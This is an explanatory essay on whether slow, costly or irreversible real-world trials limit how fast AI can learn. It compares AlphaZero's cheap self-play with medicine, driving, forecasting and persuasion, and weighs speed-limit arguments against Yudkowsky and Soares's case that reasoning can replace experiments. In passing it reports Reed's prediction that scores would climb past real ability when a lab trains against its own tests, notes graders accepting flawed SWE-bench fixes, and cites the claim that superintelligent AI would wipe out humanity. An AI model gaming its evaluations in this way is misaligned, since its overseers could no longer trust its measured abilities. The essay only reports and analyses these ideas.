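# Whether slow, costly and irreversible trials limit what AI can learn by trial and error

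## How game-playing programs learn, and what a trial costs them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, observes what happens, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to make high rewards more likely. The program's rule for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy, and whatever responds to its actions is called its environment. The best-known successes of reinforcement learning are in games. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaZero, which started from random moves, studied no human games, and within hours or days overtook the strongest existing programs at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

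How far AlphaZero's method can go outside games is an open question. David Silver, the first author of the AlphaZero papers, now has a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, valued at $5 billion. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with the methods DeepMind used for games. The doubt is that a chess program can lose a million games harmlessly, while mistakes in fields such as medicine can kill people. How much this difference matters depends partly on what AlphaZero does with each trial. A trial is one attempt at a task whose outcome the learner observes. For AlphaZero it is one game, and elsewhere it might be one laboratory test or one treated patient.

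### One training cycle

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a board position, it outputs a probability for every possible move, **p**, and a number, *v*, that estimates how the game will end for the player to move (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). Before training, the weights are random, so both outputs are useless.

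The cycle begins with play. Before each move the program runs 800 simulations, each following one line of moves from the current position on a board held in memory. Within a simulation the program favours moves that the network rates as probable, moves that led to good positions in earlier simulations, and moves that it has seldom tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and that estimate influences where the next simulation goes. The program then counts how often it tried each immediate move. These counts give a new set of probabilities, **π**, and the program picks its move in proportion to them, with some random noise so that it occasionally tries moves it would otherwise neglect. This process of looking ahead is called search. Silver and Barreto, in *Simulation-based search*, describe it as alternating between estimating how good the current policy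 is and using that estimate to form a better one.

The program then does the same for the other side. This method is called self-play because the same network plays both sides.

When the game ends, the rules settle the result, *z*, as −1, 0 or +1. The program now goes back over the positions from the games it has played and changes the weights so as to reduce a quantity known as the loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

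Suppose the network rated White's position on move 20 at *v* = 0.2 and White went on to lose. The first term is then (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and the update adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers *v* for that position. The second term shrinks as the network's move probabilities get closer to those from the search. The third term, where θ is the weights and *c* is a small constant, discourages large weights, which is a standard way to avoid fitting the training games too closely.

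The updated network then plays more games, and the cycle repeats. The program improves because search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, and the network learns to guess immediately the moves that previously took 800 simulations to find. The next search starts from that better guess. Training on the results of finished games also ties the network's value estimates to real wins and losses. AlphaZero is the standard example of a search-based learner, a program that improves by generating many candidate actions, scoring their results and learning from the scores.

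In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (*Science*, December 2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate copy of their program for each game. They used 5,000 tensor processing units (chips that Google designed for neural networks) to play the games and 16 newer ones to update the weights, which was a lot of hardware even by the standards of the time.

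| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier champion program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | 140 million | 13 days | 30 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016) |

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint from a year earlier, listed the same figures for chess and shogi but 21 million games and 34 hours for Go. Yamashita noticed the change and asked about it on a computer Go mailing list. After training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

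Five thousand chips running for nine hours produced 44 million games of chess. That is 45,000 chip-hours, or less than four seconds of one chip's time per game, and losing a game used no more resources than winning one.

### Why the games were so cheap

Five features of board games made this possible, and the easiest to overlook is that the rules are known. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to work out the position after each imagined move, recognise the end of a game and score it. AlphaZero therefore had a flawless simulator, a program that predicts the results of actions and so replaces real trials with computed ones. A chess game of 80 moves, counting both sides, involves 64,000 simulated lines of play, all of which follow the rules exactly. The count of 44 million games does not include these simulated lines. A learner without the rules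 would need another way to look ahead.

Scoring is also instant and exact. Checkmate ends a chess game, and no one has to judge who won. Even games that ran too long could be scored, because Silver and colleagues stopped them and counted them as draws.

Games are also easy to reset to their starting state after a trial, so a failure does no lasting damage. After a chess program blunders, the pieces go back to their squares, and the program keeps a useful adjustment to its weights.

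A program can play as many copies of a game at once as the budget allows. AlphaZero's chess games, which would have taken one chip about five years, took 5,000 chips nine hours. In *AlphaZero Results*, a set of lecture slides, McAllester (2020) estimates that the program's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, fit about eight years of thinking time into three days of training.

The last feature is an opponent that improves with the learner. A beginner who plays a world champion loses every game and learns very little about which moves were better than others. In self-play the opponent is always as strong as the learner, so the learner wins some games and loses others, and the results stay informative from the first random games to the last.

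Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), gave a shorter version of this list: an environment in which an AI can practise has to be resettable, efficient (many attempts are possible) and "rewardable" (an automatic process can score each attempt). Mathematics and programming also meet these conditions, and the same method has worked well there. In a year-end review that Willison also quotes, Karpathy described training against automatically checkable rewards as a standard new stage in making language models in 2025. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language, began with around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. A proof checker is as quick and strict as the rules of chess, and a failed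 proof, like a lost game, is a small loss.

Silver and Sutton accept that agents from the game-playing period did not move successfully from simulation to reality, where problems are open-ended and rewards are hard to define. They propose letting agents learn from signals in the world itself, such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or measured levels of carbon dioxide. This may well solve the problem of where rewards come from, but it does not make them arrive any faster. An agent learning from exam results still has to wait for the student to take the exam.

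### Five ways a real trial can differ from a game

A real trial can be slow. A doctor who changes a patient's medication may wait months to find out whether the change helped, and a faster computer would not shorten the wait.

A trial can be expensive. An engineer who runs a real crash test on a new car body has to wreck a car each time.

Learning by trial and error can be dangerous. AlphaZero began by playing random moves, but a self-driving car that began by steering randomly on a public road would kill people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that developers of self-driving cars followed a loop much like self-play. Better driving gave access to more realistic conditions, which supplied better data, which improved the driving. The loop took more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because safety limited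 how much larger each round could be than the one before.

A trial can be irreversible, meaning that it puts some states out of reach for good. Removing a kidney may help a patient greatly, but nobody can return the patient to the state before the operation and try a drug instead. An irreversible action is therefore not necessarily harmful, though irreversibility and harm often go together. A bad state with no exit is called a trap.

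A trial can be unrepeatable even when it is reversible. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. A trader who bought shares that afternoon could sell them again, but nobody can rerun the afternoon, placing a different order to see what changes. AlphaZero, by contrast, can return to move 20 of any game and play something else.

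Many real trials have several of these properties at once, and money helps with some more than with others. A well-funded hospital system can make up for slowness by treating many patients in parallel, but no amount of money can recreate the exact conditions of a past trial.

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) described most of this in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, which lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems. Four of them concern trials directly: learning from fixed logs of what an earlier controller did, learning on the real system from few samples, respecting safety constraints while learning, and coping with long delays before an action's reward arrives. The other five include very large numbers of possible actions, poorly specified goals, and operators who want to understand what the policy is doing.

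They contrast real systems with simulated games, where data is effectively unlimited and poor actions have no consequences. A real system is usually slow, fragile or expensive, and often there is only one of it, so a program can't train on thousands of copies. They add that almost any physical system can damage itself or its surroundings, and that a learner on a real system has no separate practice period and must perform acceptably from the start. This is a severe constraint for a method that begins by playing at random. In a follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) formally defined each obstacle, measured its effect on leading algorithms and released a set of test tasks that reproduce the obstacles in simulation.

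### Speed limits and ceilings

Suppose chess were like medicine and AlphaZero could play only one game a day. Its 44 million training games would take about 120,000 years, or about 120 years if it played 1,000 games a day in parallel. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish three-sevenths of the way through training, so at the faster rate it would reach that point in roughly 52 years, assuming the games were spread evenly over training.

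Even the 120-year figure is optimistic, because it assumes that every result arrives on the day of the trial. If each result took six months, the total would grow by only six months, since the trials overlap. But the learner would always be choosing its next 1,000 actions before seeing the results of about 180,000 earlier ones.

In another respect, the calculation overstates the difficulty, because it assumes a learner that starts from nothing and needs as many trials as AlphaZero did. A sensible designer would not build a medical AI that way. The main dispute is over how many trials a better-prepared learner would need.

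Arguments about AI often confuse a speed limit, which bounds how quickly performance can improve, with a ceiling, which bounds the performance a learner can ever reach. Let *n*(*t*) be the number of trials a learner has completed by time *t*, and let *f*(*n*) be its performance after *n* trials, so that its performance at time *t* is *f*(*n*(*t*)). Slow or expensive trials reduce *n*(*t*) but don't change *f*, so they don't change the ceiling, which is the level *f* approaches as the number of trials grows. A learner that gets more out of each trial has a steeper *f*, or better sample efficiency. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measure sample efficiency by the smallest amount of data a learner needs to pass a chosen level of performance.

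Danger and irreversibility are different because they can change *f* itself. If a hospital forbids testing a treatment, the learner never gets to try it, and if that treatment is the best one, the learner will miss it unless it can find out some other way. If one mistake permanently closes off part of the environment, later learning cannot reopen it. Learning theorists have proved exact results about how much a learner can lose this way.

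Some limits on performance would remain even if trials were fast, cheap and reversible. In chess, no program can do better than perfect play, which most experts believe leads to a draw. Silver and Sutton argue that a program whose rewards come from human judges also faces a ceiling, because it cannot discover strategies that the judges fail to appreciate. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that chance alone limits performance in some fields. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, because the error that remains after skilled forecasting is mostly noise.

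If slow learning puts success 120,000 years away, then for anyone now alive it has the same practical effect as a limit on what can be learned. But if success is 120 years away, a tenfold gain in sample efficiency would cut the wait to 12.

This leaves two questions. The first is how much real trials slow learning in medicine, engineering and finance when an AI can also use simulators, past records and its own reasoning. The second is whether any property of real trials, especially irreversibility, also limits what the AI can learn, however long it continues.

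## The case that real trials set a speed limit on AI

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who compared self-driving cars with AlphaZero, think real trials slow AI down a great deal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, partly because much of its learning has to happen in the world. They expect its capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, so this argument is about a speed limit. Their claim about ceilings in a few fields is separate and needs its own test.

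### Why testing can only grow step by step

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as reinforcement learning, from AI applications, such as self-driving taxis. Better methods often make applications easier to build. Large language models made it almost trivial to build a translation app, and AlphaZero needed little more than the rules of a game and enough computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor think this trend fails for tasks that are hard to simulate and in which errors have serious consequences. If it held everywhere, developers would eventually have one system that could do any job without special preparation.

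Self-driving cars are their main example, because safety required each round of testing to be only somewhat larger than the last. Suppose a company has to get from 10,000 test miles a year to 10 million, and needs two years at each level to show that its cars are safe enough for the next. If it can raise its mileage tenfold each time, it needs three steps, or six years. If it can only double its mileage, it needs ten steps, or 20 years. Buying more cars would not help, because the company is waiting for evidence of safety. AlphaZero, by contrast, could use all 5,000 of its chips from the start, while it was still playing at random.

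The rounds are necessary because some failures appear only in use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, gives the example of Waymo taxis that crowded into a car park reserved for idling and honked at each other in the middle of the night. Narayanan and Kapoor give a more serious example, a tool made by the hospital software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting a diagnosis a doctor had already made.

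The same difficulty affects tasks in which a mistake is merely annoying. A program that learns to book travel by trial and error will buy some wrong tickets, and customers won't tolerate that for long. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for cases where an AI may be able to do a task, but not dependably enough for anyone to hand it over. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan wrote that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing.

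What AI learns by doing is also hard to pool across organisations. AlphaZero's 44 million chess games all trained one network. But much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads, and what an AI learns about handling complaints at one company may be useless at another. Privacy rules and trade secrets keep companies from sharing the lessons that would carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to learn separately in each sector, and sometimes in each organisation. They compare this with factory electrification, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, which industries learned to do through experiment.

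The last step of the argument concerns knowledge that nobody has yet. An AI can read what people already know about a disease, but to find out whether a new drug or economic policy works, someone has to try it on people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that societies probably will not let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly, and that they should not. Because societies could decide otherwise, this part of the speed limit is partly a choice. A government could relax a cap on how many patients a company may enrol, but it could not speed up a drug that takes six months to act.

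Faster adoption of AI does not necessarily give it more trials to learn from. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario of very fast progress, objects to the idea of a speed limit in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that the most aggressive users will set the pace. Its leading example is doctors, 76% of whom, according to one study, used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. If AI learns from use, faster use should mean faster learning. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan seldom returns months later to report whether the patient recovered, so the developer usually sees the question but not the outcome.

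Haste has sometimes backfired where outcomes are visible, as with self-driving cars. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo and had a worse safety record. It then lost its licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a big part of why it fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Four companies (Cruise, Waymo, Uber and Tesla) are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that a developer can lose the right to run trials by running them too fast.

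### Tasks that nobody has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He disputes a popular forecast in which companies automate AI research, AI then improves itself inside a data centre, and superhuman ability in every field soon follows. Reed thinks the last step would fail because AI inside a data centre has no supply of real problems to practise on.

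The argument starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they practise. Reed cites their uneven abilities. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to practise law. He also cites the way companies now train their models. Mechanize, a firm that builds practice environments for AI, describes each one as a week's work by a single engineer to fix a single failure. Reed reasons that if skills spread easily from one task to another, nobody would need to fix failures one at a time.

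For most tasks, AI lacks the right kind of material to practise on. The internet holds a vast amount of writing about negotiating, managing and selling, but very few step-by-step records of people doing these things. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Programming is the major exception because the written code is the work itself, which helps explain why AI has advanced faster at programming than at most other jobs. Reed thinks that if the internet had never existed, building a coding AI with today's researchers and computers would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks AI companies are already in this position for most other tasks.

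The usual answer is that future AI will learn more from each example. Reed replies that sample efficiency multiplies the value of data, and a thousand times zero is still zero. That is true, but few fields offer no relevant data at all. Someone opening their first restaurant has already eaten in restaurants, handled money and worked with other people. How much relevant data there is depends on how far skill in one task carries over to another, so this reply rests on the earlier claim about practice. Reed concedes that training may generalise better than he supposes, though he would have expected AI companies to have demonstrated it by now. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why AI should stay less data-efficient than people, or stop at their level.

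If the isolated lab writes its own practice tasks instead, it needs a way to score them. Reed invokes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people start trying to score well on it. For example, the length of a report is a fair sign of the work behind it until a manager starts paying by the page. AlphaZero never had this problem, because winning the game was both the measure and the goal.

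Most measures of AI ability are only rough proxies for it. In SWE-bench, a widely used test, models fix problems in real software. According to Reed, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Programming is one of the easier fields to grade, and a lab testing whether its AI could win a presidential election would have far less evidence. Reed predicts that a lab cut off from the world would see its scores climb towards superintelligence while real ability lagged behind. That prediction is probably too strong for any field with a decent test, since maintainers would accept more than half of those solutions. Still, the gap should widen as the lab trains harder against the same test with no outside check.

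Reed also considers an AI that learns on the job. Such a system could be deployed knowing little about restaurants or elections and master them within days. But the lab would first have to invent the learning algorithm, and it would need a varied set of real problems to test different versions on. Some of the information the AI lacks, such as what customers will want, does not exist until a market produces it.

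Reed argues that AI companies will have to collect the missing data by putting AI to work across the economy, or by rebuilding parts of the economy themselves. A company could, for example, build factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, which would be expensive and slow. Reed still does not think superintelligence is impossible, and he doubts that the world will look remotely normal in 50 years.

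### Forecasting, where chance may set a ceiling

The claim about ceilings rests on chance, not on the cost of trials. The error that chance leaves in even the best possible prediction is called irreducible error. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the forecaster's average score is

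*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, a forecaster who says 60% gets an average Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better, and one who says 70% gets 0.21. Practice can improve the first forecaster's average score by at most 0.01, because the remaining 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the election itself.

Hardly anyone disputes that such a floor exists. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that trained people are already close to it in some important fields. They extend their prediction about elections to geopolitical events in general, and apply it particularly to teams of people with simple software tools. The AI Futures Project accepts the floor but sees no reason to put it at the human level. It argues that an observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were at the limit, and one in 2010 would have thought the same of individual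 superforecasters, the unusually accurate amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified.

The floor also depends on what the forecaster knows. If a good late poll justifies raising the 70% to 90%, the floor drops from 0.21 to 0.09. AI could lower the floor this way because it can read much more than a person can. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an agent that worked through Amharic election results in PDF files from Ethiopia's electoral board to answer one tournament question. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the company that built the agent, says an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

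The best live test comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, with zero meaning a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals' lead statistically significant? |
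|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots were far behind in mid-2025 but had almost caught up by the following spring. In the summer ranking, which listed people and bots separately, individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

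A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Early in 2026 the superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equated with about a year of AI progress. By July the institute judged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up, though it noted that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although randomised trials had shown that teams do better.

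Good Judgment also suspected copying. ForecastBench shows its entrants the current prediction-market price for many questions, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked every entrant with enough settled market questions and found that none, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price it was given. The superforecasters' median forecast and one AI system came closest. This result does little to locate the floor, because it would be expected if market prices were already near the floor or if most entrants leaned on the price. Some people do report beating the market. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a start-up founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction exchange in seven months. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about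 it.

So the prediction about forecasting still stands, by about a quarter of a point. If chance sets the limit, the bots should now level off near the professionals' accuracy. Otherwise, they should pull ahead over the next few seasons. The human level is moving too, which complicates the comparison. The Metaculus review *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate. De Neufville thinks AI agents are not close to their ceiling, because some of their faults are mundane. Many still can't read web pages that depend on JavaScript, for instance.

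### Persuasion, where the limit was typing speed

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since reported the largest relevant test, with almost 7,000 participants in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a chat about something unrelated.

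AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them, in which they could see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

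The gap closed only when the researchers slowed the AI down. Normally it wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to write at the debaters' length and pace, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise speed as a human weakness but say it is irrelevant in most areas. In text conversations, though, speed accounted for all of the AI's advantage. If chance limits how persuasive anyone can be, the human persuaders were far below that limit.

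The prediction, however, was about self-interest, and participants give nothing up by changing their opinions. In the fourth experiment, which came closer to testing it, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier study that used a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity of their own accord. By that standard Hackenburg and colleagues have not tested the prediction, since nobody in their experiments did anything seriously against their own interests. AI's influence on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the donation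 experiment.

### What would count against the speed limit

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an exchange published in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who expects much faster change, asked Narayanan what evidence would count against his view. They agreed that the main thing to watch is transfer, meaning how well training in settings where trials are easy to run, such as games and code, carries over to messier work. Narayanan said that either significant transfer from games to open-ended tasks or truly convincing simulations would be strong evidence against the speed limit.

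Narayanan also named more specific tests, and the most convincing would be a developer, working entirely or mostly in a lab, building any real-world skill such as driving a car, planning a wedding or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. His view would also change considerably if a general assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026 that could reliably send emails and book flights without special preparation. He would find even a slow, expensive agent that shopped reliably "super convincing", because he expects costs to fall quickly.

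In forecasting and persuasion, AI's general training has already transferred well. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, the biggest difference between bots in the first four Metaculus seasons was whether the builder had used one of the newest general-purpose models, and simple bots built on such models finished in the top five. Hackenburg and colleagues also used general-purpose models, steering them with written instructions based on earlier persuasion experiments. In both cases AI reached or passed expert level with little practice at the particular task. But both tasks consist largely of reading and writing, where Reed would expect AI to do well, and errors in them do little harm. Narayanan treats the harm errors cause as a separate obstacle from the difficulty of collecting data. A bot that misjudges an election loses points in a tournament, but a wedding planner who books the wrong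 date ruins an event that the couple can't easily repeat.

Cotra suggested that after ten million attempts at video games, an AI might still need 10,000 real examples to become a lawyer, rather than ten million. If a developer could observe 1,000 legal cases a year from start to finish, collecting them would take ten years instead of 10,000.

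## The case that better reasoning can replace many trials

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that waiting for experiments will slow a very capable AI much less than most people expect. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. An obvious objection is that such an AI would have to wait for experimental results like anyone else. They respond in the book's online supplement, on a page titled *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They accept that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not invent things a thousand times faster, but they say that thinking can often replace experiments.

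Their starting point is a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which go on riding to the shop and back on a horse. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour. The whole trip becomes 2.5 times faster, and no car could make it more than three times faster. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project needs *H* hours of thinking at human speed, an AI thinks *s* times faster, and the project also needs *k* rounds of experiments, one after another, lasting *d* hours each. The project then takes

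*T* = *H*/*s* + *kd*

Experiments that run side by side count as one round. As *s* grows, the thinking time shrinks to almost nothing, leaving only the wait, *kd*. The AI can go faster than that only with fewer or shorter rounds.

Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways an AI could avoid slow tests or get answers sooner. It could find the answer in observations that people have already made. It could think of a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many quick but unreliable tests in parallel. It could test many things at once and separate their effects afterwards. It could build equipment that runs experiments faster. Or it could build something that works whichever of its guesses is right, and skip the test.

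### Answers already in the data

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of rereading old data is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1919 Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington photographed the stars around an eclipsed sun and found that the sun's gravity bent their light as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares say that physicists waited eight years for this test, but that the wait delayed no real progress because careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's theory accounted for the difference without any adjustable number that he could have tuned to fit it.

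Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, explains why this counted. For two theories A and B and some observations D,

P(A given D) / P(B given D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D given A) / P(D given B)]

The last fraction compares how probable the observations are under each theory, and it is the same whether the observations came before or after the theory. Einstein's theory predicted Mercury's orbit, which was very improbable under Newton's, so the fraction was huge. Yudkowsky and Soares call the demand for new observations a crutch for a civilisation whose scientists suffer from hindsight bias and sometimes cheat.

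However, new observations can also rule out formulas that fit old data by luck, which would matter even to a superintelligence. Suppose an AI searches a million formulas for one that fits some old measurements, and each wrong formula has a one-in-a-thousand chance of fitting by luck. About a thousand wrong formulas will fit. An honest reasoner would recognise that a formula could fit by luck, but the old measurements could not help it choose among those that fit. It could favour the simplest one or measure something new.

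The same difficulty arises when two theories make the same predictions about everything seen so far. The last fraction in Bayes' rule is then 1, and the data favour neither theory. Yudkowsky once claimed that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame. titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, calls this wrong or at least misleading. At the Earth's surface, the predictions of general relativity and Newtonian gravity differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. An imaginative reasoner might still think of relativity, but the video would give it no reason to prefer relativity to Newton's theory.

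The history of relativity still contains a good deal of evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares. In 1911, eight years before the eclipse, Einstein published a figure for the bending of light that was half the correct one. He corrected it in 1915 by completing the theory, before anyone had managed to measure the effect. Kaiser (2026), in *Secret Clocks*, a history of relativity's role in satellite navigation, describes other effects that Einstein and his colleagues deduced from general principles rather than from observations. In 1905 Einstein concluded that a moving clock runs slow, and two years later that gravity slows clocks too. Compelling evidence for the first effect came in 1938, and a widely accepted measurement of the second in 1959–60. In 1920 the physicist Adriaan Fokker complained to Einstein that the theory "still has to limp along on a single leg", meaning the Michelson–Morley experiment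 on the speed of light.

Sometimes scientists have already run the right experiment and need better reasoning to interpret it. In 1913 Georges Sagnac sent light in opposite directions around a spinning platform and found that the two beams returned out of step. He took this as proof that relativity was wrong, although Max von Laue had derived the same effect from relativity in 1911. But relativity is a favourable example because it turned out to be true. Physicists have also believed elegant theories that failed their first test, and those cases make less appealing examples.

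### Quicker tests, and more of them

Kaiser's history also gives a good example of a quicker test. Astronomers who tried to measure gravity's effect on time in sunlight were still arguing about their results in the 1930s. Robert Pound and Glen Rebka later measured it in a 22-metre tower inside Harvard's physics building. A decade after that, Hafele and Keating flew atomic clocks around the world. According to DVIDS, a US military news service, the clocks lost 59 billionths of a second going east and gained 273 billionths going west. Yudkowsky and Soares correctly say that a civilisation with satellites could have tested the theory in less than a day.

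But each of these tests needed an instrument that nobody had in 1915. Pound and Rebka relied on a newly discovered effect in atomic nuclei, and engineers built the first atomic clocks with electronics left over from wartime radar. An AI in 1915 that thought of the tower experiment would first have had to develop the means to run it, which would have taken more experiments. A quick test of one question often depends on slow work that others have already done on a different question.

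Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all three billion letters of human DNA, as an example of how clever people remove bottlenecks. They say that it finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and that its researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years. The budget figures match those in NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the announcement by the American institute that led the project, but most of the mapping happened earlier than they say. A draft covering 90% of the gene-containing part was ready in June 2000, almost three years before the end, and the researchers spent the remaining time reducing the number of gaps from about 150,000 to fewer than 400. The project did speed up late, though, since it finished its first human chromosome only in 1999, its ninth year.

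The Human Genome Project had advantages that most research lacks. The sequence was known to exist, because human cells contain it. Twenty centres could read different stretches at the same time. The standard for success was exact, at fewer than one error in 10,000 letters, and a laboratory could easily check a stretch by reading it again. Repeated reading also shows how many quick, unreliable tests can replace a good one. If a machine misreads one letter in 100 and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote of five readings will be wrong only about once in 100,000 letters, which is well within the standard.

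Repetition stops helping when the tests share a fault. If each of *n* tests has a random error of typical size σ and all of them share a bias *b*, the expected squared error of their average is

σ²/*n* + *b*²

More tests shrink only the first term. The genome project ran into this problem in its last gaps, where the DNA had unusual structures that the machines of the time could not read reliably. NHGRI said that closing them would take individual research projects and new technology rather than more industrial-scale reading. The problem is more serious in drug research, because testing a drug on a thousand dishes of liver cells won't reveal a side effect that appears only in a whole body. Also, unlike with a genome, nobody knows beforehand whether there is a cure to find.

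Statisticians have been testing many things at once for about a century, though Yudkowsky and Soares give no example of it. Suppose an engineer wants to know how each of seven changes affects an engine's fuel use. The engineer can estimate all seven effects from eight runs, arranged so that each change is present in four runs and absent from the other four, with the other changes evenly balanced between the two groups. Every run then contributes to every estimate. Comparing each change separately with the unchanged engine would take 32 runs to give equally precise estimates. The eight-run method assumes that the changes don't affect each other. If two changes save fuel only in combination, the results can be misleading, and the engineer needs more runs or some prior knowledge of how engines work.

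Their ideas for faster equipment are more speculative. An AI might order a single bacterium that carries the genetic code for every drug it plans to make, or design one that takes instructions by radio, so that it doesn't have to wait for human laboratory staff. This would remove the delays between experiments, which can be long, but the bacterium would still need time to grow.

### Building for every possibility

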